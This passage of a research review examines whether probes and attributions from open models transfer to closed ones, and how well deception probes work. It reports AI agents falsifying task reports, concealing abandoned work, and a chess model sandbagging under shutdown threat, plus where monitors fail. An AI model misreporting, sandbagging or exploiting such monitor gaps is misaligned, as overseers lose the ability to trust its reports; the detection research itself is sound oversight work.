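Probes transfer only slightly better between models in the same named family. In Bakker and Louizos's safety task, probes moved within a family had an average AUROC of 0.849, against 0.808 between families. Similar size made no difference. However, models that share a family name may have been trained separately, and family made a larger difference to the underlying geometry than to these scores. When the researchers hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them from their distances alone, they recovered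 47% within families on Toxic-chat and 5% across families. Random matching would recover 0.16%.

Sharing a base model connects two models much more closely. Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it for particular behaviour, so the fine-tuned version starts from the base model's coordinates. Bakker and Louizos trained probes for unsafe prompts on two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. The original probes lost between 0.05 and 0.10 AUROC when applied directly to the fine-tuned models, without anchors or a map. Direct copying between Llama and Mistral had failed altogether. However, the Qwen fine-tuning used only 256 or 512 examples, and commercial models undergo far more fine-tuning.

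Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, is another reason to care about a shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, found in their experiments that it generally happened only when both models came from the same base model. A short calculation shows why. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and suppose a small amount of training moves the teacher to θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction of the change. For a given input, let g be the gradient of the output at θ₀.

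1. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ε(g·d).
2. One step of training the student to imitate the teacher moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of ε(g·d)g.
3. The dot product of that move with d is a positive multiple of ε(g·d)², which can't be negative.

So imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst not away from it. A student that starts from different weights has a different gradient, g′, so step 3 gives (g·d)(g′·d), which can be positive or negative.

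This is a reason to doubt that distillation, meaning training an open model on the closed model's outputs, would make a better proxy. If an outsider trains Llama on Claude's answers, the two models have different starting points. Llama may come to write like Claude, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it to acquire Claude's unexpressed traits or internal directions. When Cui and colleagues trained a model to imitate GPT-4, its AUROC for predicting which of GPT-4's TruthfulQA answers were correct rose by only 0.03. Distillation is more promising when a company has built its closed model on a public base model and an outsider can start from the same one. Even then, Cloud and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't show that a probe would carry over.

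### From transferred probes back to replay

Anchors, maps and adapters only change the coordinates in which a probe reads the target model's activations. The probe still needs those activations when it runs, so the direct evidence from these methods supports transferred probes.

Similar representations across models support replay indirectly. If many models represent harmful requests in compatible ways, a probe on one of them is probably detecting something about the requests and not a quirk of that model. This makes it more plausible that a proxy could recognise the same property in a closed model's transcript, but it doesn't show that the proxy is capable enough to do so. The probe from the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.948 because it was applied to the 70-billion-parameter model's activations. Such a probe scored 0.682 on the small model's own activations, which are all that a replay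 through the small model would provide.

The same gap appears when the property is a fact about the target. Sadeghi and Becker built a probe for questions that a model can't answer correctly, with labels taken from each model's own attempts. The probe kept 89% to 96% of its above-chance AUROC when moved to another model, but the labels agreed only moderately between models, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65. An outsider could use an open model to learn what such a probe should look like, but the open model's activations on a given question would mostly indicate whether the open model can answer it.

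## Whether models that give the same answers have the same reasons

A parallel run assumes that two models that behave alike do so for the same internal reasons, which the transfer experiments don't test. Dadfar relied on this assumption in reasoning from Llama's "loop" to Claude's. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internals to check it, but some closed models return log-probabilities, which allow a partial test. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta use them to measure surrogate fidelity, meaning how well a measurement on the proxy predicts the same or a related measurement on the target.

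### What two log-probabilities reveal

Suppose a model must answer a question with "true" or "false". Let z be its last-layer vector, after the final rescaling, at the position where it is about to answer. Let t and f be the model's stored vectors for the two words, and C the logarithm of the sum that normalises the probabilities. Then

log P(true) = z·t − C

log P(false) = z·f − C.

An outsider can't work out C from a handful of log-probabilities, because it depends on the whole vocabulary. But C is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

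ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(t − f) = z·v.

The log-odds ℓ is positive when the model favours "true". It has the same form as a probe's score, except that the direction v comes from the model's output layer and needs no separate training. An outsider can obtain ℓ without knowing z or v.

If the researcher removes a sentence from the prompt and asks again, z changes to z′. With Δz = z − z′, the log-odds change by

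Δℓ = Δz·v = |Δz| |v| cos(Δz, v).

Chlenski and colleagues call Δℓ the sentence's attribution. A positive value means the sentence pushed the model towards "true". Its size depends on how far the vector moves along v. Movement perpendicular to v, however large, doesn't affect the answer.

### Four levels of fidelity

The researchers compare two models with r², the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. r² is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. In the table, m is any internal measurement, such as how much the model attends to a sentence, the size of Δz, or the cosine between Δz and v.

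| Level | Formula | What it compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | r²(ℓ(proxy), ℓ(target)) | How strongly each model favours each answer | Log-probabilities from both |
| Attribution | r²(Δℓ(proxy), Δℓ(target)) | How each sentence pushes each model | Log-probabilities from both |
| Mechanistic | r²(m(proxy), m(target)) | How each model's internals respond | Internals of both |
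| Cross-level | r²(m(proxy), Δℓ(target)) | The proxy's internals with the sentences' effects on the target | Internals of the proxy, log-probabilities from the target |

Cross-level fidelity is the closest to what a parallel run needs, since it goes from an open model's internals to a closed model's behaviour.

A low r² also means that no learned linear map can both carry the proxy's vectors accurately to the target's and line up the two models' answer directions. With such a map, one model's log-odds and attributions would be a constant multiple of the other's, and r² would be 1. The models could still resemble each other in looser ways.

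Two models can make the same prediction but have different attributions. In an invented example, both models read a three-sentence passage about a bridge and are asked whether the bridge is closed to cars. Both answer "true" with log-odds of 3.0, a probability of about 0.95.

| Sentence removed | Closed model's log-odds | Attribution | Open model's log-odds | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | 2.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
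| "Since 2015 only trams and bicycles may cross it." | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| "Drivers use the tunnel half a mile north." | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The closed model's answer depends on the rule about trams and bicycles. Without that sentence, it would answer "false". The open model's answer depends mostly on the sentence about the tunnel. Their predictions are identical, but the r² between their attributions is 0.01. A researcher who traced how the open model processes the tunnel sentence would be studying something that hardly affects the closed model's answer.

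An attribution gives only part of a model's reason for an answer, because it identifies which part of the prompt the answer depends on but not how the model uses that part. Two models with the same attributions could still compute their answers differently, so comparing attributions is a lenient test of whether models that give the same answers have the same reasons.

### Results from eleven models

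The study covers four sizes of Qwen 2.5, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers read the internals of the Qwen models and the smallest Llama, and used the other six through APIs. Their main benchmark is BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. They removed one sentence at a time, including the instructions and the question, from 3,270 prompts, for a total of 27,516 removals. The table shows the median r² across pairs of models.

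| Test | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, removing sentences, all 55 pairs | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, removing sentences, 30 pairs of an open model and an API model | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, removing single words, all pairs | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a blank) | 0.224 | 0.152 |

Models' attributions also agreed less than their predictions on ANLI, where models judge whether one statement follows from another, and on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. Attributions agreed only slightly more within model families than between them, with median agreement on BoolQ of 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them.

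Random variation in the APIs explains almost none of the disagreement. When the researchers repeated the whole BoolQ test five times, GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.953 between runs, and correcting every pair for this noise raised the median correlation only from 0.451 to 0.455. The closed models did change over time, however. Gemini's results were identical in all five repeats but correlated at only 0.925 with its results from about two months earlier. An auditor who has validated a proxy against a closed model may need to validate it again after an unannounced update.

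Some of the agreement also doesn't depend on the sentences' content. For example, removing the question pushes almost any model away from its answer. When the researchers shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position, and matched the two models' answers, an r² of 0.175 remained. For passage sentences alone, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models share some sensitivity to content.

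Models agreed less in how they responded to changed instructions than in how they responded to removed sentences. On the hardest part of ANLI, Chlenski and colleagues tried ten alternative system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The new prompts raised the average r² between models' predictions from 0.385 to 0.480, but the shifts that the same prompt caused in two models had an average r² of only 0.092. Even for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions had an r² of 0.84, the shifts were almost unrelated (0.095). Auditors often vary a model's instructions to see how its behaviour changes, and on this evidence a proxy's response would be a poor guide to the target's.

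### Holding the correct answer fixed

The revised study of November 2026 qualifies the contrast between predictions and attributions. The correct answer is "true" for some BoolQ questions and "false" for others. Any two competent models will have positive log-odds on most of the "true" questions and negative log-odds on most of the "false" ones, so their log-odds will be highly correlated even if their degrees of confidence are unrelated.

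Suppose that on three "true" questions one model has log-odds of 4, 5 and 6 and another has 6, 3 and 6. On three "false" questions, each model has the same values with minus signs. The r² between the two models' log-odds is 0 within each group but 0.90 over all six questions.

Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each group:

| BoolQ questions | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs (of 55) whose predictions agree more |
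|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

The gap narrows or disappears once the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses among questions that both models got right. It is therefore too simple to say that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons for it. In their earlier workshop abstract, Chlenski and colleagues called agreement in predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying findings from one model to another. Agreement is still insufficient, because that conclusion depends on the level of attribution fidelity, not on the gap. Even when both models are right, the proxy's attributions fail to explain 44% to 49% of the variation in the target's.

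Agreement in predictions is still useful for choosing a proxy, because pairs of models with higher prediction fidelity on the mixed questions nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94).

### Attention patterns agree but predict little

Attention weights determine how much information a token takes from each earlier token, and people often use them to judge which tokens mattered to the model's output. When averaged within each open model, the weights were closely correlated between models, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

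This is partly because attention weights are never negative, while a sentence can shift an answer in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the shift, attention accounted for 19.9% of the variation in its size. For passage sentences alone, it accounted for 13.6%, or 11.4% after controlling for sentence length.

The size of Δz in the proxy did better, accounting for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions for passage sentences. The first version of the study missed this because it included the system prompt, and removing an instruction changes the vector a lot but barely changes the answer. A proxy's internals can therefore indicate moderately well how much a passage sentence matters to another model, but this measure doesn't show the direction of the sentence's effect.

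Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, help explain why attention patterns are so similar across models. They measured the total attention each token received in 67 open models on 850 documents. On average, a model's ranking of tokens by attention correlated at 0.87 with the other models' consensus ranking for the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus ranking for a different document. They conclude that the total attention a token receives is a property of the text. If nearly every model distributes attention over a document in the same way, finding that pattern in a proxy reveals little about any particular target model.

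Maiorca and colleagues also found that models largely agree on how strongly each token influences the prediction of the text that follows. Across 16 models, the average correlation with the consensus was 0.77. This is consistent with the low agreement on attributions, because their measure ignores direction and covers the whole text instead of a single answer. Two models can both be sensitive to a sentence about a tunnel even if the sentence makes only one of them more likely to answer "true".

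### When Qwen and GPT-4o rely on the same sentence

A proxy may work well on some prompts even if its average r² doesn't show it, so Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to identify those prompts from the proxy alone. For each prompt, they defined the proxy's support as the size of the push from the passage sentence that most strongly supported the proxy's own answer. In the bridge example, the open model's support is 2.8, from the tunnel sentence.

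They then ranked the BoolQ prompts by the support of Qwen 2.5 14B. Qwen's most influential passage sentence was also GPT-4o's in 82% of cases in the top third, compared with 47% in the rest. In the top third, guessing would have matched GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Much of the agreement can therefore be reached without a model, but Qwen improves on it.

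The result held for all six API models, with match rates of 76% to 86% in the top third and 43% to 53% elsewhere. In the top third, Qwen matched a typical API model about as often as two API models matched each other (78%). Qwen's confidence could not be used in place of support, because the prompts on which Qwen was most confident had no higher rate of matching sentences. This is because a model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

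This is good evidence that an open model can sometimes be used to find what a closed model's answer depends on, and that measurements of the open model can help identify when. But the evidence mostly covers answers stated outright in a single sentence. Qwen answered "true" to 82% to 86% of the top-third prompts. When it answered "false", the matching rate was only 53% to 68%, perhaps because such answers often depend on what the passage leaves out, which can't be tested by removing a sentence.

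The method also does badly on mistakes that the proxy doesn't share. When an API model answered a top-third prompt wrongly, its and Qwen's most influential sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time if Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but only 40% to 49% of the time if Qwen answered correctly. Auditors usually want to explain a closed model's misbehaviour, and the proxy is least informative when it doesn't share that misbehaviour.

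### Other tests of the premise

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, found a similar mismatch within one family. They fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 on two classification tasks, and the accuracies on each task were within six percentage points of one another. They then estimated each word's influence with LIME and SHAP, two standard methods that query the model on many altered versions of the input. For each pair of sizes, they listed each model's three most influential words and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. This score averaged 0.17 to 0.21 with LIME and 0.26 to 0.57 with SHAP. Two lists with one word in common score 0.2, and random choices from a 25-word input would average about 0.075. Since LIME and SHAP gave such different results, some of the mismatch may come from the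 methods themselves.

Even training one model to match another's outputs doesn't preserve the original's internal mechanisms. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a smaller student model trained to match GPT-2's outputs. They disabled components to find which ones each model needed to continue a number sequence. The student had compressed several functions into single components and dropped other components, including an early attention component that detects previous numbers in the sequence. A smaller model can't keep everything, so a student of equal size might preserve more. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes training a student to match the teacher's internal components as well as its outputs, which made their mechanisms more similar. This requires access to the teacher's internals, so an outsider can't do it with a closed model.

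A mechanism may not even carry over between versions of a task in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits, the sets of connected components that produce a behaviour, on 136 pairs of task variants. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs in two of the four tasks, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. A researcher who finds what makes Llama misreport an email clean-up may therefore have explained Llama's behaviour on only one version of that task.

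### What a defender of proxies can still claim

Proxies can still help explain a model's behaviour. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, used small open models to produce LIME and SHAP explanations for GPT-4o, with over 90% of the fidelity of explanations made by querying GPT-4o itself. They first run a statistical check on each task, comparing the proxy's explanations with the target's, and then use the proxy only on inputs where both models give the same answer.

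The proxy's explanations also helped identify misleading examples that the researchers had planted in GPT-4o's prompts. Removing the examples these explanations identified brought accuracy on a sentiment task to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% with random removal.

Their measure of fidelity is less strict than a comparison of attributions, though. It is how often a simple model fitted to the proxy's responses predicts GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs. If most alterations leave the answer unchanged, an explanation can score well without identifying the words that GPT-4o's answer depends on.

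Agreement can be much higher when the proxy processes the target's own response, as in replay. *AttriBoT* (2024) removed sentences from source documents and measured how much less likely a 70-billion-parameter Llama's response became. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated with the large model's at 0.94, an r² of 0.88. On BoolQ, the median attribution r² between the same small model and larger Llamas was 0.450. The difference probably comes from the task, because both models in *AttriBoT* scored the same response and a few sentences usually contained the information needed for it.

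There is also a theoretical argument for proxies. Maiorca and colleagues prove that if two smooth models have nearly the same next-token probabilities, their outputs must respond similarly to small changes in the input. The idea is easiest to see with two curves. Suppose they differ by at most δ everywhere within a distance r of some point, and the slope of their difference changes by at most B per unit of distance. If their slopes at that point differ by s, the gap between them must change by at least sr − Br²/2 over the distance r. It can't change by more than 2δ, so

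s ≤ 2δ/r + Br/2.

With δ = 0.01, B = 1 and r = 0.2, the slopes can differ by at most 0.2, and the limit shrinks as the curves get closer.

Two models can give the same answer to a prompt and respond differently when it changes, just as two curves can cross at a point and have different slopes there. To use the theorem, an auditor would need the models' probabilities to match closely over the whole vocabulary and on slightly altered inputs. Maiorca and colleagues found that models with closer predictions agreed more on which tokens mattered, but they tested this only on models that share a tokenizer.

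Newer models may satisfy this condition better. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models and human readers pick out of a text. Two models from 2024 had an agreement score of 0.056, while two from 2026 had a score of 0.178, over four times the level between human readers. The closed models in the surrogate-fidelity study date from 2024 and 2025, so its figures could understate how well current models match. But choosing the same sentences is again a similarity in behaviour, and gives little evidence of how each model chose them.

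### Untested models and untested behaviour

Chlenski and colleagues had no results for Claude or GPT-5, and they lacked some data for the models they did include. The APIs returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when GPT-4.1 was almost certain of one answer, the other answer could be missing from the list. In a typical pair involving GPT-4.1, only 75% of the removals were usable, and the unusable ones were those on which a model was most confident.

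An outsider could instead estimate the log-odds by asking the same question many times. With 100 answers and a true probability of 0.95, the standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.46, which is too large to detect attributions of 0.1 or 0.4 like those in the bridge example. Some of GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ exceeded 30 in absolute value, so the less likely answer would practically never appear.

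Auditors can measure a closed model's attributions directly if it returns log-probabilities, so they don't need a proxy for them. A proxy would be more valuable when the model doesn't return log-probabilities, but auditors then have few ways to check whether the proxy's attributions match the closed model's.

The tests also differ from the situations that concern auditors. The models had to answer immediately in a word or two, whereas current closed models usually reason at length first. The questions had known answers, and the prompts gave the models no reason to deceive anyone. In an audit for deception, the reason for an answer may not be in the prompt. Removing the line that marks the customer as a business would change the recommendations of FAR.AI's supplier-promoting model. But an ordinary proxy does not have the goal of promoting a supplier, so its response to the same removal would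 not reveal that goal.

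## Detecting deception

Researchers first built deception probes to detect lies by the same model whose activations the probes read. Replay uses these probes or similar ones, so it matters how well they have worked on a single model before a second is added.

### Probes on a model's own lies

The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researchers present a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, as the model's own reply under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record activations for every token of the reply except the last five, so the recorded part stops before the words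 that would make the statement true or false. The probe learns to predict from these activations which instruction the model received.

The recorded words are the same in both cases, so the probe can only use how the instruction changes the activations. It still detected lies that looked nothing like the training examples, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately failing an evaluation.

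Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the test used each reply's average score. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-play conversations, down from 96%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

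This kind of training is better suited to detecting a model's own lies than to replay. The probe learns how an instruction to deceive affects the model that receives it, but in a replay the proxy receives such an instruction only if the transcript contains one. When a closed model lies because of its training, or because of a system prompt that the auditor can't see, the proxy has to recognise the lie as an outside reader, and the training examples didn't teach the probe to detect that recognition.

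### From one kind of lie to another

In later tests, these probes often failed when the kind of lie changed, even on the model whose activations they were trained on. Natarajan and colleagues applied the standard probe to ten sets of lies and honest replies by Gemma 2 9B, and its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored only 0.374 on one set, in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned. Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

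To find out what affects a probe's performance, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Picking the best of these for each test set raised the average score to 0.797, but this used the test labels, so it is an upper bound that an auditor could not count on reaching. A single pair of instructions, chosen using separate examples, averaged 0.721. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

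*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) showed the same weakness on a larger scale. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 there, so it scored the honest reply above the lie in 88% of pairs. Reversing the scores would make it a good detector, but only someone with labelled examples could know to reverse them. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them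 at the same threshold.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several types of probe on four of these datasets with Mistral Small 3.1. A standard probe trained on other examples of deception had an average AUROC of 0.47. Probes trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, although they read the activations after a follow-up question about deception. The activations therefore held usable information that training on other lies didn't uncover. More flexible probes didn't help. On one dataset, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 two thirds of the way through, so the choice of layer could determine whether the probe tended to score deceptive responses above or below honest ones.

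An informal test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters had a similar result. It was also a form of replay, because the tester ran replies by Llama 3.3 70B through the smaller models. For each model, the tester trained a probe on each of three sets of lies. AUROC averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on unseen examples from the same set, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different set. In all five models, the probes trained on role-play rated deliberate failures on a test as less deceptive than honest attempts.

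Al Zami and colleagues show how wording can mislead a detector. In the dataset of hazardous questions, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The researchers built a new direction by having models play characters who deny knowing things, and it flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether true or false. When they compared only replies with identical wording, their main role-play directions mostly did no better than random ones.

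They had more success with a direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. But this direction depends on what the model knows, so in a replay it would indicate whether the proxy knows the answer. A closed model may know many answers that the proxy doesn't.

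Bad labels may cause some of the failures. Cooney and colleagues checked a Liars' Bench dataset in which models give wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. Their checker model disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer can be mislabelled as a lie. But random label errors would pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value of 0.12.

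Detectors that give a verdict in words have the same difficulty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from twelve settings for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In one setting, a chess-playing model chose a weaker move after a system prompt warned that it would be shut down if it played too well. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer a single question about whether the reply was a lie. On the kinds of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters also worked on the chess example, since both involve a claimed inability, but it didn't carry over to factual lies.

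There is also a little evidence from the internals of a closed model. Cooney and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who found that probes like Goldowsky-Dill's performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The best evidence that probes can generalise comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who responded to poor generalisation by using much more training data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including chats, deception games and conversations in which an assistant misdescribes its own tool calls. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing another. Performance was still improving at the full size of the training set, and the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987. Narrow training data therefore explains part of the earlier failures. Every probe also did far worse on the smallest model in each family,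 so an auditor who chooses a small proxy to save money should expect a similar loss.

### Training on text that someone else wrote

Researchers call a text on-policy if the model whose activations they read also wrote it, and off-policy otherwise. The scripted replies in Goldowsky-Dill's training set are off-policy, and so is everything the proxy processes in a replay.

Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied the difference in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*. Al Zami and colleagues cite it for the finding that probes suffer when their training text comes from another source. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives figures for two sizes of Llama. When the models had received an added instruction to deceive, the detectors separated deceptive from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. For deception without such an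 instruction, the figures were much lower:

| Model | Detector trained on the model's own text | Detector trained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Training on a model's own text improved the detector, especially for the larger model, but the detector still wasn't good. A plausible reason for the improvement is that a model's activations while it writes a lie include whatever led it to choose those words. When it reads another writer's lie, its activations include its reaction to words it might never have chosen, and a probe trained on that reaction may detect little when the model itself lies.

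These results test off-policy training on a model's own lies, which is not the situation in replay. Four combinations are possible:

| Training text | Used on the model's own text | Used on another model's text |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | A developer monitors a model with examples of its own lies | Replay with a probe trained on the proxy's lies |
| Written by others | The combination that does badly in the Llama tests | Replay with a probe trained on other models' transcripts |

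In replay, a probe trained on the proxy's own lies faces a mismatch, because the proxy is reading text that another model wrote. Training the probe on other models' transcripts avoids this, since the proxy reads those transcripts just as it will in the audit. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes for unsupported claims this way. The warning about off-policy text is therefore no reason to avoid such training for replay, though it is a reason not to treat the resulting probe as a detector of the proxy's own lying.

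Hollinsworth and colleagues' data includes something close to a test of this combination. They tested probes on Qwen3.5-397B with 5,000 unseen FIBS transcripts, none of which Qwen had written. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.925, averaged over six layers. A small transformer that takes several layers and tokens together as input reached 0.998. The task was easy, because the statements mostly contradict something earlier in the transcript and the unseen examples came from the same 28 sources as the training examples. But the result shows that probes on a large open model can detect falsehoods of this kind in text the model didn't write.

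Replay can also lose almost no accuracy when the two models are closely related. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the researchers trained Llama models further, then used the original Llama's activations to check the new versions' replies. This missed the same share of deceptive replies, within the margin of error, as a probe trained and run entirely on the new version's activations. But an outsider seldom has the model from which a closed one was trained.

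### A replay test on closed models

AgentDecept, the benchmark that produced the false report about deleted Gmail threads, directly tests whether replay can detect deception by closed models. Zhang and colleagues built 477 simulated tasks that put an agent under pressure to misreport, such as an order from a manager, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. In one, a user asks the agent to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the attached label is unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

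Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether each run was deceptive. Among the runs it could decide, it found deception in 24.8% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5. It sorted the cases into falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a known and important fact) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

The researchers replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained one linear probe for each type on the activations at layer 27. Concealment and equivocation were rare, so they had Gemini 3.8 Flash write additional deceptive and honest dialogues from twelve templates. They scored each run by its highest-scoring token, set thresholds on neutral turns and tested the probes on runs by Gemini models:

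| Detector | Deceptive and other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms per turn | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 37 and 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three probes | 39 and 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

At the 1% setting, the falsification probe caught 7 of 37 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could reasonably be from about 10% to 34%.

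The false-alarm rates in the table are per turn, so they accumulate over a run. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the share of innocent 16-turn runs with at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

at the 1% setting. It would be 56% at the 5% setting, and 45% for a run that used all 60 permitted turns at the 1% setting. On these figures the probe would be almost worthless. It would flag 19% of the runs with a false report and 15% of the innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

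However, the independence assumption is weak, because turns in the same run share a user, an app and often a problem that the agent keeps mentioning. If a failed attachment raises the probe's score on one turn, it will probably raise the score on the next few turns too. False alarms then cluster in a few runs, and most innocent runs have none.

The published AUROC suggests that this is what happened. Let F be the share of innocent runs that score above the 1% threshold. The probe missed 81.1% of the deceptive runs, which means that they scored below that threshold, so every innocent run above it outranks all of them. The share of wrongly ranked pairs must therefore be at least 0.811 × F. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the probe ranked only 2.1% of pairs wrongly, which gives

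F ≤ 0.021 / 0.811 ≈ 2.6%.

The same calculation at the 2% setting gives a limit of 4.9%, compared with 28% under independence. The calculation assumes that the AUROC comes from the same run-level scores as the detection rates, as the description of the method implies. If so, an alarm at the 1% setting has a likelihood ratio of at least 7.

How much such an alarm should worry an auditor depends on how often the target model falsifies reports. The judge found falsification in 90 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7 of 405 by GPT-6 Astra. If the probe's error rates were the same on both, a likelihood ratio of 7.3 would raise the probability of a false report from 20% to 64% for Gemini, but only from 1.7% to 11% for GPT-6 Astra. The test included only Gemini runs, so nobody knows whether the error rates would carry over to GPT-6 Astra. An auditor could avoid most of this reasoning by counting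 how many of the target's runs raise an alarm when they are known to contain no falsification.

### What the AgentDecept labels measure

The judge read each agent's messages together with the execution record and a run of the same task without the pressure. To label something falsification, it required an explicit claim that the record contradicted, but not evidence that the agent knew the claim was false. Under the rules, an agent that trusted a corrupted tool result it had no reason to doubt was excused. But an agent that invented a success was treated the same as one that had lost track of a failed call, so the probe's AUROC of 0.979 measures how well it detects visible misreporting, not intent to deceive.

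The labels for concealment and equivocation come closer to measuring intent, because the judge had to cite evidence that the agent already knew the fact. But all but two of the 39 deceptive runs in the combined test involved falsification, so the test provides almost no evidence about cases like the following one, involving Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asked to add and remove songs on Spotify, Sonnet added the songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

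The probe may also have learned some habits of Gemini models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the runs and wrote the extra training dialogues, and Gemini models wrote the test runs. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for a text classifier trained on the same labels, so it isn't clear whether the proxy's activations helped or whether phrases typical of a false success report would have been enough to detect the deception.

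Al Zami and colleagues describe a control for testing whether a detector relies on a model's state or only on its text. They take transcripts from a model fine-tuned to lie and run them through both that model and the original model. If the detector finds the lies only in the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to that model's state. If it finds them equally well in the original's activations, the text is enough to detect them. A researcher could use the same comparison on open models to estimate how much of a deception probe's success would remain when transcripts are replayed through another model. A replay could not distinguish two models with identical transcripts.

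### Whether a probe adds anything to a judge

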